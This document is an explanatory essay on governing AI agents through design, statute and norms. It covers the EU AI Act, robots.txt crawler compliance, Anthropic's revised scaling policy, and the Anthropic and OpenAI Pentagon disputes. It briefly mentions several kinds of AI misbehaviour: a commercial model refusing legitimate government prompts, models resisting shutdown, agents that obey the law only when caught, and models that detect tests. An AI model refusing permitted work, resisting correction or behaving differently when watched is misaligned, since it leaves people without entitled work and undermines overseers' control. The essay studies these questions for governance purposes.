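Architecture requires more information in advance than liability rules do. A duty of reasonable care covers even mistakes that nobody wrote a rule for, such as forwarding a supplier's medical records. It also lets the company choose its own precautions, which makes sense because the company usually knows its business better than a legislature does. But a court needs information afterward to establish what the agent did, why, and what a safeguard would have cost. If the company kept no logs, it may be unable to explain what happened, and its victims may be unable to prove their case.

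A gate also can't compensate anyone. If a gate blocks a legitimate payment because the supplier register is outdated, the supplier could miss its own payroll even though the gate worked as written. A court could award the supplier damages under its contract, provided the customer can pay.

Courts usually have to explain their decisions, while a gate may return only "deny." Conway's ruling explained why a missing age check might count as a defect, so other judges can adopt or reject the reasoning, and developers can redesign their products accordingly. Settlements produce no such explanation. Character.AI and Google did not disclose the terms of theirs, so other developers can't tell what the missing safeguards cost the two companies.

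## What happens when a statute orders the architecture?

A company might install a permission gate because it fears paying damages, but a legislature can also order it to. The 1994 wiretapping statute for telephone networks was an order of this kind.

Wagner (2004) argued in *On Software Regulation* that law and software influence each other even without such an order. People the law doesn't protect tend to protect themselves with software, so repealing a rule can lead to more regulation, written by programmers. Stronger legal rights reduce the incentive to build technical barriers. A legislature can also directly control what the software does, which Wagner called legal preemption.

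### Outcomes, features and processes

These statutes are of three kinds, and AI companies now face all of them. Some forbid an outcome, some prescribe a technical feature, and some require a process and leave the design to the company.

The EU's AI Act forbids certain outcomes. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, such as social scoring. The newest ban, which took effect on December 2, 2026, covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. A company can comply by retraining its model, filtering its outputs or both. Because a model can't check consent, the company may have to block more than the law forbids.

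Article 50(2) of the Act also requires companies whose systems generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that this duty applied to new systems from August 2 and to older ones from December 2. A company must include the mark even if it has a better way to prevent deception.

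California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026 and requires both a process and a feature. An operator must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to crisis services, but the operator decides the rest. For users it knows are minors, the operator must also display a reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. The reminder may do little good, and the protocol could do much more. But a regulator can easily check for the reminder, whereas someone has to judge whether the protocol works.

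The AI Act's logging and oversight duties fall between ordering a feature and ordering a process, because they require a capability but leave most of the mechanism open. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. For other high-risk systems, companies have to work out which events are relevant.

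*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs of inputs, outputs, times and tool calls won't satisfy this duty where people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from how they divide the work. If a clerk at the furniture maker approved a fraudulent payment, such a log would show the time of the approval, but not whether the clerk had looked at the supplier register or had assumed that a colleague had already phoned the supplier.

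According to a recital accompanying Article 14's duty of effective human oversight (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee built-in constraints that the system cannot override. Such constraints resemble a permission gate outside the agent's control. But recitals only help courts interpret a law, so this one doesn't create a separate duty to build a gate.

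| Duty | What the law fixes | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on eight practices, such as social scoring | Outcome | Applies since February 2025 |
| EU ban on AI that generates nonconsensual sexual images | Outcome | Applies since December 2, 2026 |
| EU marking of synthetic content | Feature | Applies to new and older systems |
| California's companion chatbot law | Process, plus a reminder | Applies since January 1, 2026 |
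| EU logging and oversight, for uses such as hiring and credit scoring | Capability | Due December 2, 2027 |
| EU logging and oversight, for AI in regulated products | Capability | Due August 2, 2028 |

### Why the high-risk duties are late

Most of the high-risk duties were due on August 2, 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* notes that the regulation entered into force on July 27, six days before the old deadline.

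One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the law, which helps when the law requires something as vague as "effective" oversight. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

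Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels only gained time. Raposo mainly objects that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, which a later deadline doesn't fix. A different objection is that the Act is wrong about where risk lies.

### Why the Act fits agents badly

Gardhouse and colleagues describe the Act as *artifact-centric*. It regulates models and systems as bounded objects whose risks a company can largely identify before putting them on the market. But an agent's risk also depends on its tools, its permissions and the people it deals with.

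One of their examples is an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending machine. The first version lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. Anthropic tried again with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, and results in its own offices improved substantially. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. This is only an anecdote, but it shows that an assessment in one office can be a poor guide to how a system will perform in another.

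The Act applies its strictest system-level rules mainly according to a system's intended use. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include paying invoices, so the furniture maker's agent would probably fall outside those rules whether it could spend €500 or €5 million. If the company also had the agent rank job applicants, the system would probably become high-risk and the furniture maker would take on the duties of a provider, the Act's term for a company that supplies an AI system. The original provider would have to help with documentation, known failures and access for testing, unless it had clearly stated that customers should not adapt the system for high-risk uses.

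Classification can also depend on what a provider's documents say. Under draft guidelines from May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer isn't enough if other materials suggest such uses. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 percent of 106 uses of AI.

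Some of the duties are also hard to apply to agents. The Act requires "accuracy," which makes sense for a credit-scoring model whose predictions turn out right or wrong. An agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency against equity, and there may be no single correct answer. Article 14 calls for a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state, but an agent that has already sent the first of two linked payments may have no safe state to stop in.

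Gardhouse and colleagues also find a gap between the duties of providers and deployers. A provider must either build in oversight measures or specify them for the deployer. The deployer must monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it, and suspend its use if certain risks appear, but it has no clear duty to put the specified measures in place. A provider could recommend a second approval for large transactions, and a deployer could arguably skip it without breaking the Act.

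California and New York have passed laws on the most advanced AI, and these laws base their strictest duties on who the developer is. This avoids some classification problems, but it misses a small company with a dangerous agent. Gardhouse and colleagues would rather look at the tools and permissions around agents, and at the contract, tort and financial law that already governs them. For example, a rule that banks may only accept automated transfers to preregistered accounts would protect the furniture maker however the AI Act classified its agent.

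### Translating law into code

A permission gate needs exact conditions, so someone has to translate the law before a gate can enforce it. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Wiles, 2026) tests whether a language model can do this. Wiles used a logic that represents a norm as a condition and what follows from it, and asked GPT-4 to translate four English rules into working code.

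All four translations ran, but three encoded the wrong norm.

| Rule in English | What the code did |
|---|---|
| Anyone who is blond or not wearing a tie must leave the room | Ordered everyone out, including someone who wore a tie and wasn't blond |
| If a manager has to do something, the manager's secretary must write it down | Never checked whether the person was a manager |
| A satellite must be more than 200 km from the International Space Station | Measured distance along the Earth's surface and ignored altitude |

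The mistakes were easy to miss, and Wiles accepted all three translations and found the errors only when preparing the paper. Three of the four tests for the first rule involved people who did have to leave, so code that expelled everyone passed those three. For the second rule, GPT-4 wrote in a comment that Laura had no obligation because Dave was not a manager, but its code gave her the obligation. The satellite code would treat a spacecraft 400 km directly above the station as zero meters away, so a lawful operator would appear to be in breach.

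The study used a version of GPT-4 from January 2024 in one session, without repeated trials, so we can't calculate an error rate from it. Current models would probably do much better. The more lasting lesson is that a program can run without errors while enforcing the wrong law, and tests catch this only if someone has worked out the right answers independently.

Laws often specify what to do after somebody has broken them, which would be a harder problem even for a fluent translator. In an example that Wiles adapts, a cottage must have neither a fence nor a dog, but if it has a dog, it must have both a fence and a warning sign. Wiles's program can't yet reason about this kind of rule. A gate that only allows, denies or escalates has a similar limitation. Once a wrong payment has gone out, the company may have a duty to notify someone, and none of those three responses would fulfil it.

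Much of the work is also defining what counts as what. Of the 966 rules in DAPRECO, a database that formalizes provisions of EU data protection law, 619 are definitions of this kind and 271 are obligations.

Words such as "reasonable" are hard to code because lawmakers often leave them open on purpose. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this the *open texture* of law. Whether the furniture maker took reasonable care with a changed bank account might depend on the amount, the company's history with the supplier, and which frauds were common at the time. A programmer could replace that judgment with a rule such as "phone the supplier about any payment above €50,000," but the rule would permit carelessness at €48,000, and fraudsters could keep their requests below the threshold. The rule would also stay the same as business practice changed, whereas a court can expect more of companies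 once a new fraud becomes well known.

### Agents that read the law

*Law-Following AI* (2025), an article in the *Fordham Law Review*, argues that statutes need not be translated for AI systems, which can already read them and reason about them with some reliability. It proposes that the law impose duties directly on agents and require companies to design agents that obey the law. An agent would have legal duties without necessarily having any rights.

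The article contrasts these agents with *AI henchmen*, which are loyal to their users and obey the law only when doing so is useful. A henchman might still avoid most crimes, as a drug smuggler obeys the speed limit to avoid being stopped by police. The article's main concern is governments, where henchmen could replace human officials who sometimes refuse unlawful orders, and where legal immunity often weakens the threat of damages. It proposes starting with core parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law, and letting agents run some legal risk because the law is often uncertain. In the highest-stakes settings, a deployer might have to show that an agent follows the law before using it.

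A duty on the agent to follow existing law would cover situations that no programmer listed, such as a supplier accidentally sending its employees' medical records. But the duty alone wouldn't make the agent comply, because the agent has nothing for a court to take. Compliance would still depend on training and instructions, which sometimes fail. A fraudulent invoice could also try to trick the agent by citing an invented regulation that requires immediate payment. In practice, the proposal mostly requires companies to design agents that follow existing law.

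Compliance with the mandate would be hard to verify. A henchman and a law-following agent behave alike when breaking the law is likely to bring trouble, so testers would need situations in which a crime appears profitable and undetectable. Such situations are hard to stage when a model detects signs of a test.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026) proposes checking an AI agent's acts from outside the agent. Its Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) would register each AI system as a legal object tied to at least one identified person or company. Digital legal instruments attached to the system would set the limits of its authority, and software would evaluate the agent's acts against them at runtime. A "legal context clause" could bring in the current legislation, regulations and court decisions that apply to each act.

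Suppose the EU sanctioned the timber supplier's bank at noon. The furniture maker's own gate would still allow a payment at 12:05 if nobody had updated its rules. Under AULA, the evaluation should use the new sanctions and stop the payment, even though the agent and the invoice are the same.

The difficulty is knowing what the law in force requires. AULA provides for both deterministic clauses and semantic evaluation. Deterministic clauses need the kind of translation that went wrong in Wiles's test, and semantic evaluation brings back the uncertainty of a system that interprets language. A court may also interpret the statute differently later. The AULA paper lists a formal threat model and empirical validation among its open questions, so AULA is still a proposal and has not been shown to keep agents lawful.

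### Who receives the order?

Law usually works through *normative address*, communicating a rule to someone who can understand it and choose whether to comply. Architecture can work without communicating a rule. A defender of design mandates could reply that such mandates still use normative address, because they instruct a person to build something.

This is true of the company, since a provider can read Article 50, dispute its meaning in court, or ignore it and risk a fine. But the argument doesn't extend to everyone the resulting design affects. The 1994 statute imposed duties on telephone companies, not on the callers whose lines it made easier to tap. Likewise, someone who wants an unmarked AI image can't break the rule openly and defend the choice afterward, because the system adds the mark regardless.

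The design determines how much choice people keep. California's break reminder is a message, so a teenager can ignore it. A gate that blocks a payment leaves the clerk no choice unless it has an override.

### What public authorization costs

When a company designs a gate on its own initiative, it alone decides what to block. A mandate at least begins with a public decision. Elected lawmakers voted on the AI Act's marking duty, anyone can read it, and a later parliament can repeal it. President Trump issued his order on "woke" AI with the authority of an elected president but without a vote in Congress.

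But public authorization covers only what the law settles, and the AI Act leaves a great deal to companies. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that providers usually classify their own systems and assess their own compliance, without a regulator's approval before launch. Most members of the committee that writes the standards come from industry. The relevant accuracy standard provides metrics but sets no passing score. The voluntary code for advanced models lets developers choose the safeguards they consider appropriate if they justify the choice.

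Regulators can investigate and impose fines, but they need people who can tell a good justification from a bad one. The EU's AI Office reportedly had 125 staff in late 2025, spread over six units. It offers senior technical staff a base salary of $52,000 to $109,000, while METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, pays $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles. Individuals have no right to sue under the Act, so they can't easily make up for weak public enforcement.

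Lawmakers could reduce companies' discretion by writing more detailed rules, but these go out of date. Wagner warned in 2004 that attempts to write a current understanding of the internet into law were unlikely to succeed. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, lawmakers added general-purpose models late in the negotiations, and agents became common after the Act passed. It will take full effect in August 2028, more than seven years after the proposal.

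Waiting has drawbacks too, because courts must then decide, after something has gone wrong, which safeguards were necessary. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a suit that California filed against OpenAI on November 16, 2026, after incidents that included the Hugging Face break-in. The state alleges that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

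Mandates work best for features that stay useful as the technology changes and that outsiders can check, such as logs, marks on synthetic content and off switches. A legislature could reasonably require every payment agent to record which rule allowed each payment and who could have overridden it. It shouldn't write the furniture maker's €50,000 limit into law, because a sensible limit for a company that buys timber in bulk would be far too high for a corner shop.

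## How far do norms constrain AI companies and users?

The furniture maker's clerks phone any supplier whose bank details have changed, though no statute requires it. They do so because their colleagues expect it, and because a clerk who skipped the call and lost €48,000 would find it hard to face them. A *norm* is a shared expectation like this one, which people enforce through approval, reputation or conscience. Lessig gives the example of an online knitting group in the 1990s, where anyone who brought up politics could expect angry replies.

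AI developers often publish their norms about testing and releasing models as safety frameworks or codes of conduct. Their employees also have professional norms, which can conflict with their employer's plans. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but it dropped that commitment in February 2025.

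Norms among users have little effect on what someone types to a chatbot in private, because only the operator can see it. They work better in public. When Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned answers written with ChatGPT in December 2022, its members could at least report suspicious ones.

### A file that asks crawlers to stay away

Researchers can measure compliance with one norm unusually well, because every breach is recorded in a website's logs. A *crawler* is a program that automatically visits and downloads web pages, for a search engine or to train an AI model. Since 1994, website owners have been able to post a file called robots.txt that lists which pages each crawler may visit. To keep out OpenAI's crawler, the furniture maker would write one line naming GPTBot and another disallowing every page. A compliant crawler reads the file first and leaves if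 it is disallowed, but the file can't stop a crawler from downloading the whole site anyway.

Search engines had a good reason to respect site owners' wishes, since they copied pages and sent visitors in return. AI has weakened that exchange. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a successor to robots.txt, cites a Pew study of 900 US adults in March 2025. They clicked a traditional search result in 8 percent of visits when an AI summary appeared and in 15 percent when none did. They clicked a source cited in the summary in 1 percent of visits with a summary. Pew doesn't claim that the summaries caused the difference. Many site owners had already begun restricting AI crawlers before the study. In April 2023, hardly any robots.txt files restricted them. A year later, the restrictions covered more than a quarter of the text that AI training datasets drew from the most actively maintained sites.

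Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested whether crawlers obey robots.txt by changing the file on one busy university website every two weeks. They began with almost no limits, then asked most crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, then to keep to one section of the site, and finally to stay out entirely. Average compliance fell from 62 percent for the delay to 31 percent for the single section and 26 percent for the total ban. Even the 62 percent figure overstates the file's effect, because many crawlers were already that slow before the delay was requested.

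The averages hide large differences between AI crawlers.

| Crawler | Operator | Promised to follow robots.txt? | Kept to one section | Stayed out entirely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Yes | 13% | 100% |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | No | 90% | 20% |
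| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 0% | 3% |

Kim and colleagues list 28 crawlers and similar tools. Of the 18 whose operators had promised to follow robots.txt, 11 complied with the total ban at least 90 percent of the time. None of the ten without a known promise reached 40 percent. The promises may not have caused the difference, since companies that intend to comply are more likely to make one, and several of the ten are general tools that anyone can run anonymously. Impostors using a well-known crawler's name can also lower its measured compliance. Still, *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) mentions a study with a similar pattern, in which major AI crawlers generally respected the file.

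In each of the two stricter tests, 15 of 47 crawlers didn't fetch robots.txt, so a site owner who edits the file can't assume that crawlers will read the change.

### From a request to a barrier

Website owners can also keep crawlers from getting their pages by blocking the crawlers' network addresses, making visitors solve a puzzle, or trapping crawlers in an endless supply of fake pages. Few small businesses have time for this, but many route their traffic through a network company that can do it for them. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites.

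A site that blocks a crawler no longer depends on the operator's goodwill, although operators can sometimes get around a block by changing addresses. Cloudflare's setting also reverses the default by keeping GPTBot out for site owners who have never heard of it and would have let it in under robots.txt. One company's choice can therefore shift what counts as normal on the web, which is close to Tien's worry that architecture distorts norms.

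Neither method suits an owner who would allow crawling on some terms. GPTBot is the AI crawler that sites most often explicitly ban and also the one they most often explicitly allow. *terms.txt* takes this as a sign that site owners are using the format as a substitute for negotiation.

The publisher Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI, by ignoring the publisher's robots.txt instructions, had broken the US law against circumventing technical access controls. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York dismissed that claim and compared robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass. The ruling didn't decide whether copying the pages infringed copyright. It suggests that a site has a better case under the anti-circumvention law if it blocks crawlers than if it only asks them to stay out.

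European law gives robots.txt requests more weight. Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, copyright owners can opt out of commercial text and data mining, and for online material they can do so in machine-readable form. Companies that sign the copyright chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to following robots.txt. A company whose crawler ignores robots.txt may therefore violate only a norm in the United States but face legal trouble in the EU.

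### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework in which an AI company said how it would handle catastrophic risks from its own models. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. The policy relied on if-then commitments. For example, if a model became capable enough to help make biological weapons, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards, and it would pause development and release if they weren't ready in time.

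The policy, a voluntary promise, led to deployment architecture that no law required. Anthropic (2026) credits it with pushing the company to develop the input and output classifiers it now uses against biological and chemical misuse.

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic's main reason was that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers could take the lead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *Time* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

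Anthropic also said that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials took so much time that more powerful models were out before the results came in. The US government had done little about AI safety, and some of the strongest safeguards looked impossible for one company to build alone. Williams and Freund add another reason, which is that the old policy rewarded Anthropic for not admitting that a model had crossed a threshold.

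The company kept its existing safeguards but moved stronger ones, such as protecting weights from state-backed thieves, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months and to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as nonbinding.

According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and some now regard every lab's safety commitments as worthless. Williams and Freund are more sympathetic. They point out that a footnote had made the promise conditional. The 2023 version of the footnote covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of its thresholds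 without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund also prefer an honest weaker policy to a strong one that the company wouldn't follow. The footnote makes Anthropic more consistent but adds little to its credibility, because many people had understood the promise as binding and Anthropic did not correct them.

Williams and Freund regret losing the pause as a signal, because a company that stopped work would have alarmed governments far more than one that publishes a report calling the risk unacceptable and releases the model anyway. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks, and they note that Anthropic mostly evaluates itself, since outside review of its reports is required only in narrow circumstances. The text also remains easy to change, and Anthropic had issued three more versions by May 26.

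### Newer promises

Microsoft has made a promise similar to the one Anthropic dropped. In December 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, pledged in an interview to halt work on any system that might escape human control (Bloomberg, *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence*, 2025). He named no threshold or test, so outsiders would struggle to tell when Microsoft should stop.

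In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that the models must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways people can understand, and must treat any violation of the code as a failure even if they finish the task. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the company asked for public comments over six weeks and planned a revised version for late 2026, which would guide models from 2027.

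The code will influence the models only through training, whose results are uncertain, but as a norm it puts pressure on Microsoft. Once the company has said publicly that its models must accept shutdown, a journalist can report on one that doesn't, and an engineer who objects to a launch can quote the code.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French president Emmanuel Macron launched on November 9, 2026, is an attempt to address the competition problem by having many parties make commitments at the same time. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, omitting Japan's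 Sakana AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, noted that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. Without those four, a signatory that slows down still faces the problem that Anthropic described.

The declaration binds developers more firmly on some points than on others. They "commit" to mechanisms that can shut down their models, including during training and internal use. They also commit to supporting independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk." They merely "acknowledge" the danger of people stripping safeguards out of models, and "recognize the importance" of real-time monitoring. The declaration sets no deadlines or shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it is too weak. The shutdown commitment is the most useful part because an inspector could check it, but the declaration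 doesn't say who would inspect.

### When do norms hold?

Norms tend to hold when there are few actors, they can see what the others do, and they expect to keep dealing with one another. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a company gains *G* by breaking a norm, others find out with probability *q*, and they respond by withdrawing cooperation worth *L* a year for *n* years. Ignoring interest, self-interest favors compliance only if

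*G* < *q* × *L* × *n*

Suppose a crawler's operator would save $5 million in license fees by ignoring robots.txt, but would lose $20 million over ten years in blocked access and lost deals if it were discovered. A well-known company with a 50 percent chance of discovery expects to lose $10 million, so it should comply. An anonymous operator with a 5 percent chance expects to lose $1 million and will probably take the pages. This matches Kim and colleagues' finding that average compliance was lowest, at 15 percent, among programs that run a browser without a screen and rarely identify their operators.

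The calculation leaves out conscience, which can make people comply even when nobody would catch them breaking a norm, but it does show why the promise to pause was so fragile. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, they watch each other closely, and they have to keep dealing with the same governments and researchers. But a company that pauses could lose its place in the race, which is worth far more than avoiding embarrassment. Anthropic kept the safeguards it could run at what it called reasonable cost.

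Norms can also shape law before they weaken. Several companies were already voluntarily publishing frameworks for managing catastrophic risk when California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act required leading developers to do so and the EU's code of practice asked them to. A company subject to either state law can still rewrite its framework but must continue to have one.

Courts use norms too when they compare a company's precautions with those of similar companies. If most developers screen requests about biological weapons, one that doesn't will have trouble defending itself. But following industry practice doesn't always protect a company. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a radio would have warned them about. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry may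 be too slow to adopt a precaution. AI companies could therefore be negligent for dropping a cheap and effective safeguard even if they all dropped it.

US consumer protection law forbids companies to deceive their customers, so a company's published promise can become evidence against it. This lets people outside the company enforce some norms in court. It also gives the company's lawyers a reason to write "goals" instead of "commitments" when they revise the policy.

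## Who controls each lever?

The furniture maker can lower its agent's payment limit this afternoon. It can't retrain the model or make its bank reject transfers to new accounts, and it may never learn that the developer changed a classifier last week. The table shows how control is divided among the organizations and people around an AI system.

| Actor | Lever it controls alone | What it needs from others | What it usually sees |
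|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, and the checks on any model it hosts | Cooperation from whoever else hosts the model | Its training and tests, and traffic on its own servers |
| Cloud host | Computing power and network access | Changes to the model's behavior | How much computing a customer uses, and sometimes the content |
| Deployer | System prompt, permissions and gates | Retraining, or changes to the developer's classifiers | Its own records and its agent's logs |
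| User | Requests, and any approvals the deployer leaves to users | Lasting changes to the system | The answer, and whichever steps the screen shows |
| Website or payment system | Whether to accept an agent's request | Proof of who is behind the agent | Requests to its own service |
| Standards body | The text of a technical standard | Companies to adopt it, or a law that gives it force | What its members report |
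| Chip supplier | Chip design, and sales within export rules | Information about what customers run | Orders and deliveries |
| Regulator | Investigations, orders and fines | Powers from a legislature, technical fixes from companies | Reports, and whatever it demands |
| Court | Rulings and damages in the cases before it | Someone to sue, and someone to carry out the order | Evidence from the parties |
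| Insurer | Premiums, exclusions and conditions | Proof that a safeguard is running | Applications, audits and claims |

A deployer notices its dependence on the developer when a model refuses legitimate work. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. The agency couldn't fix the problem itself, so Anthropic had to work with the government and outside partners to fix it.

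Regulators have broad powers but often lack the means to use them. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the AI Act and related product law allow EU authorities to inspect premises unannounced, demand datasets and, under certain conditions, read source code. They can also ask other companies to restrict access to the interfaces through which customers reach an AI system. But the Act doesn't specify how the EU's AI Office will get the computing power it needs to test the most advanced models. The UK's AI Security Institute, by contrast, has priority access to national supercomputers.

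### How control moves with the model

Whoever runs the computers that host a model holds most of the runtime controls, so a developer can have a lot of power over the same model or very little, depending on who hosts it.

| | Developer hosts | Customer or its contractor hosts | Anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the weights? | Developer | Developer, by supplying a new model | Anyone, on their own copy |
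| Who runs the classifiers? | Developer | Customer or contractor | Whoever runs the copy, if they want any |
| Who can read the prompts? | Developer, within its privacy terms | Customer or contractor | Whoever runs the copy |
| Who can shut the model off? | Developer or customer | Customer or contractor | Only whoever runs each copy |

Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, belongs in the middle column. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes its deployment at the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Anthropic supplied the model to the Department or to a main contractor, and then couldn't alter it, shut it down or see the Department's prompts. Monitoring software gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and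 the software couldn't block anything.

Anthropic could still influence Claude Gov through training, and the Department had to ask for a new model if it wanted different weights. For everything else, Anthropic relied on a usage policy that the court called "a purely contractual limit." The developer of an open-weight model has even less control, because users can retrain it and the developer may not know who they are.

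### Anthropic's two prohibitions

In July 2025, Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to develop AI for the Department. That fall, the Department asked the company to remove every usage restriction and allow Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for each. On surveillance, he argued that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" and that nobody wrote today's laws with such abilities in mind. An agency might lawfully buy more location records than its analysts could ever read, but a model could read them all. On weapons, Anthropic thought Claude was too unreliable. In a public statement on February 26, 2026, Amodei described some uses as "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology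 can safely and reliably do."

The Department objected to a supplier having any say over lawful operations. On February 24, Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the Department and gave the company three days to accept. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

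Anthropic refused, saying it "cannot in good conscience" provide that access. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose" and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal designation followed on March 3.

Hegseth first used a supply chain law that Congress wrote to deal with adversaries who might sabotage military systems. So in its supporting memo, the Department warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior in the middle of an operation, and complained that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain." The official who wrote the memo later traced the complaint to a December meeting in which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call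 them for permission to make an exception to either prohibition. The sabotage claim had no technical basis, since Anthropic couldn't reach the deployed model. The complaint about exceptions is more reasonable, because a commander may not have time to call a vendor.

### OpenAI puts architecture first

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department on February 27. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, states the same two prohibitions and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract lets the Department use the system "for all lawful purposes," which is close to the wording Anthropic had refused.

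OpenAI relies on other protections to enforce its prohibitions, and lists "deployment architecture" first, ahead of the contract. OpenAI runs the models only in the cloud, behind a "safety stack" of classifiers and other checks that it operates and can update. It does not install the models on *edge devices*, computers in the field such as those aboard drones. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work alongside the Department. OpenAI claimed that the agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments," including Anthropic's.

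Amodei disagreed, calling OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a memo to Anthropic's staff, which the court cites from a press report. Both companies had an interest in the outcome of the comparison. OpenAI is right that it kept a kind of control Anthropic didn't have, because it runs the classifiers and can block a request, while Anthropic had to trust the customer. How much this protects anyone depends on what the classifiers can recognize and whether OpenAI can accept the consequences of acting on it.

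### Can a classifier recognize unlawful surveillance?

Suppose an analyst uploads a file of phone locations and asks for the names of everyone who visited two addresses last week. The same request, word for word, might be lawful if the phones belong to foreign intelligence officers abroad and unlawful if they belong to Americans who attended a protest.

The contract's wording makes violations harder for a classifier to detect. Under language that OpenAI added on March 2, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals," which covers "deliberate" tracking, including with data bought from commercial brokers. Including purchased data addresses part of Amodei's concern about gaps in the law. But a classifier can't determine intent from a spreadsheet, and it may lack information about the nationality of the people listed or the analyst's legal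 authority.

A classifier can scan for warning signs, such as thousands of US phone numbers in one file. OpenAI could also make analysts state their legal authority before they search such a file. A dishonest analyst could give a false one, but this would leave a record that an inspector could check.

The cleared staff could investigate the difficult cases if there were enough staff. Suppose the Department sends 100,000 requests a day and the classifier flags 1 percent. At ten minutes each, those 1,000 reviews would take about 167 hours, which is a day's work for 21 people working eight-hour days. OpenAI says its researchers will be "in the loop and help improve systems over time," but that doesn't commit them to reviewing individual requests.

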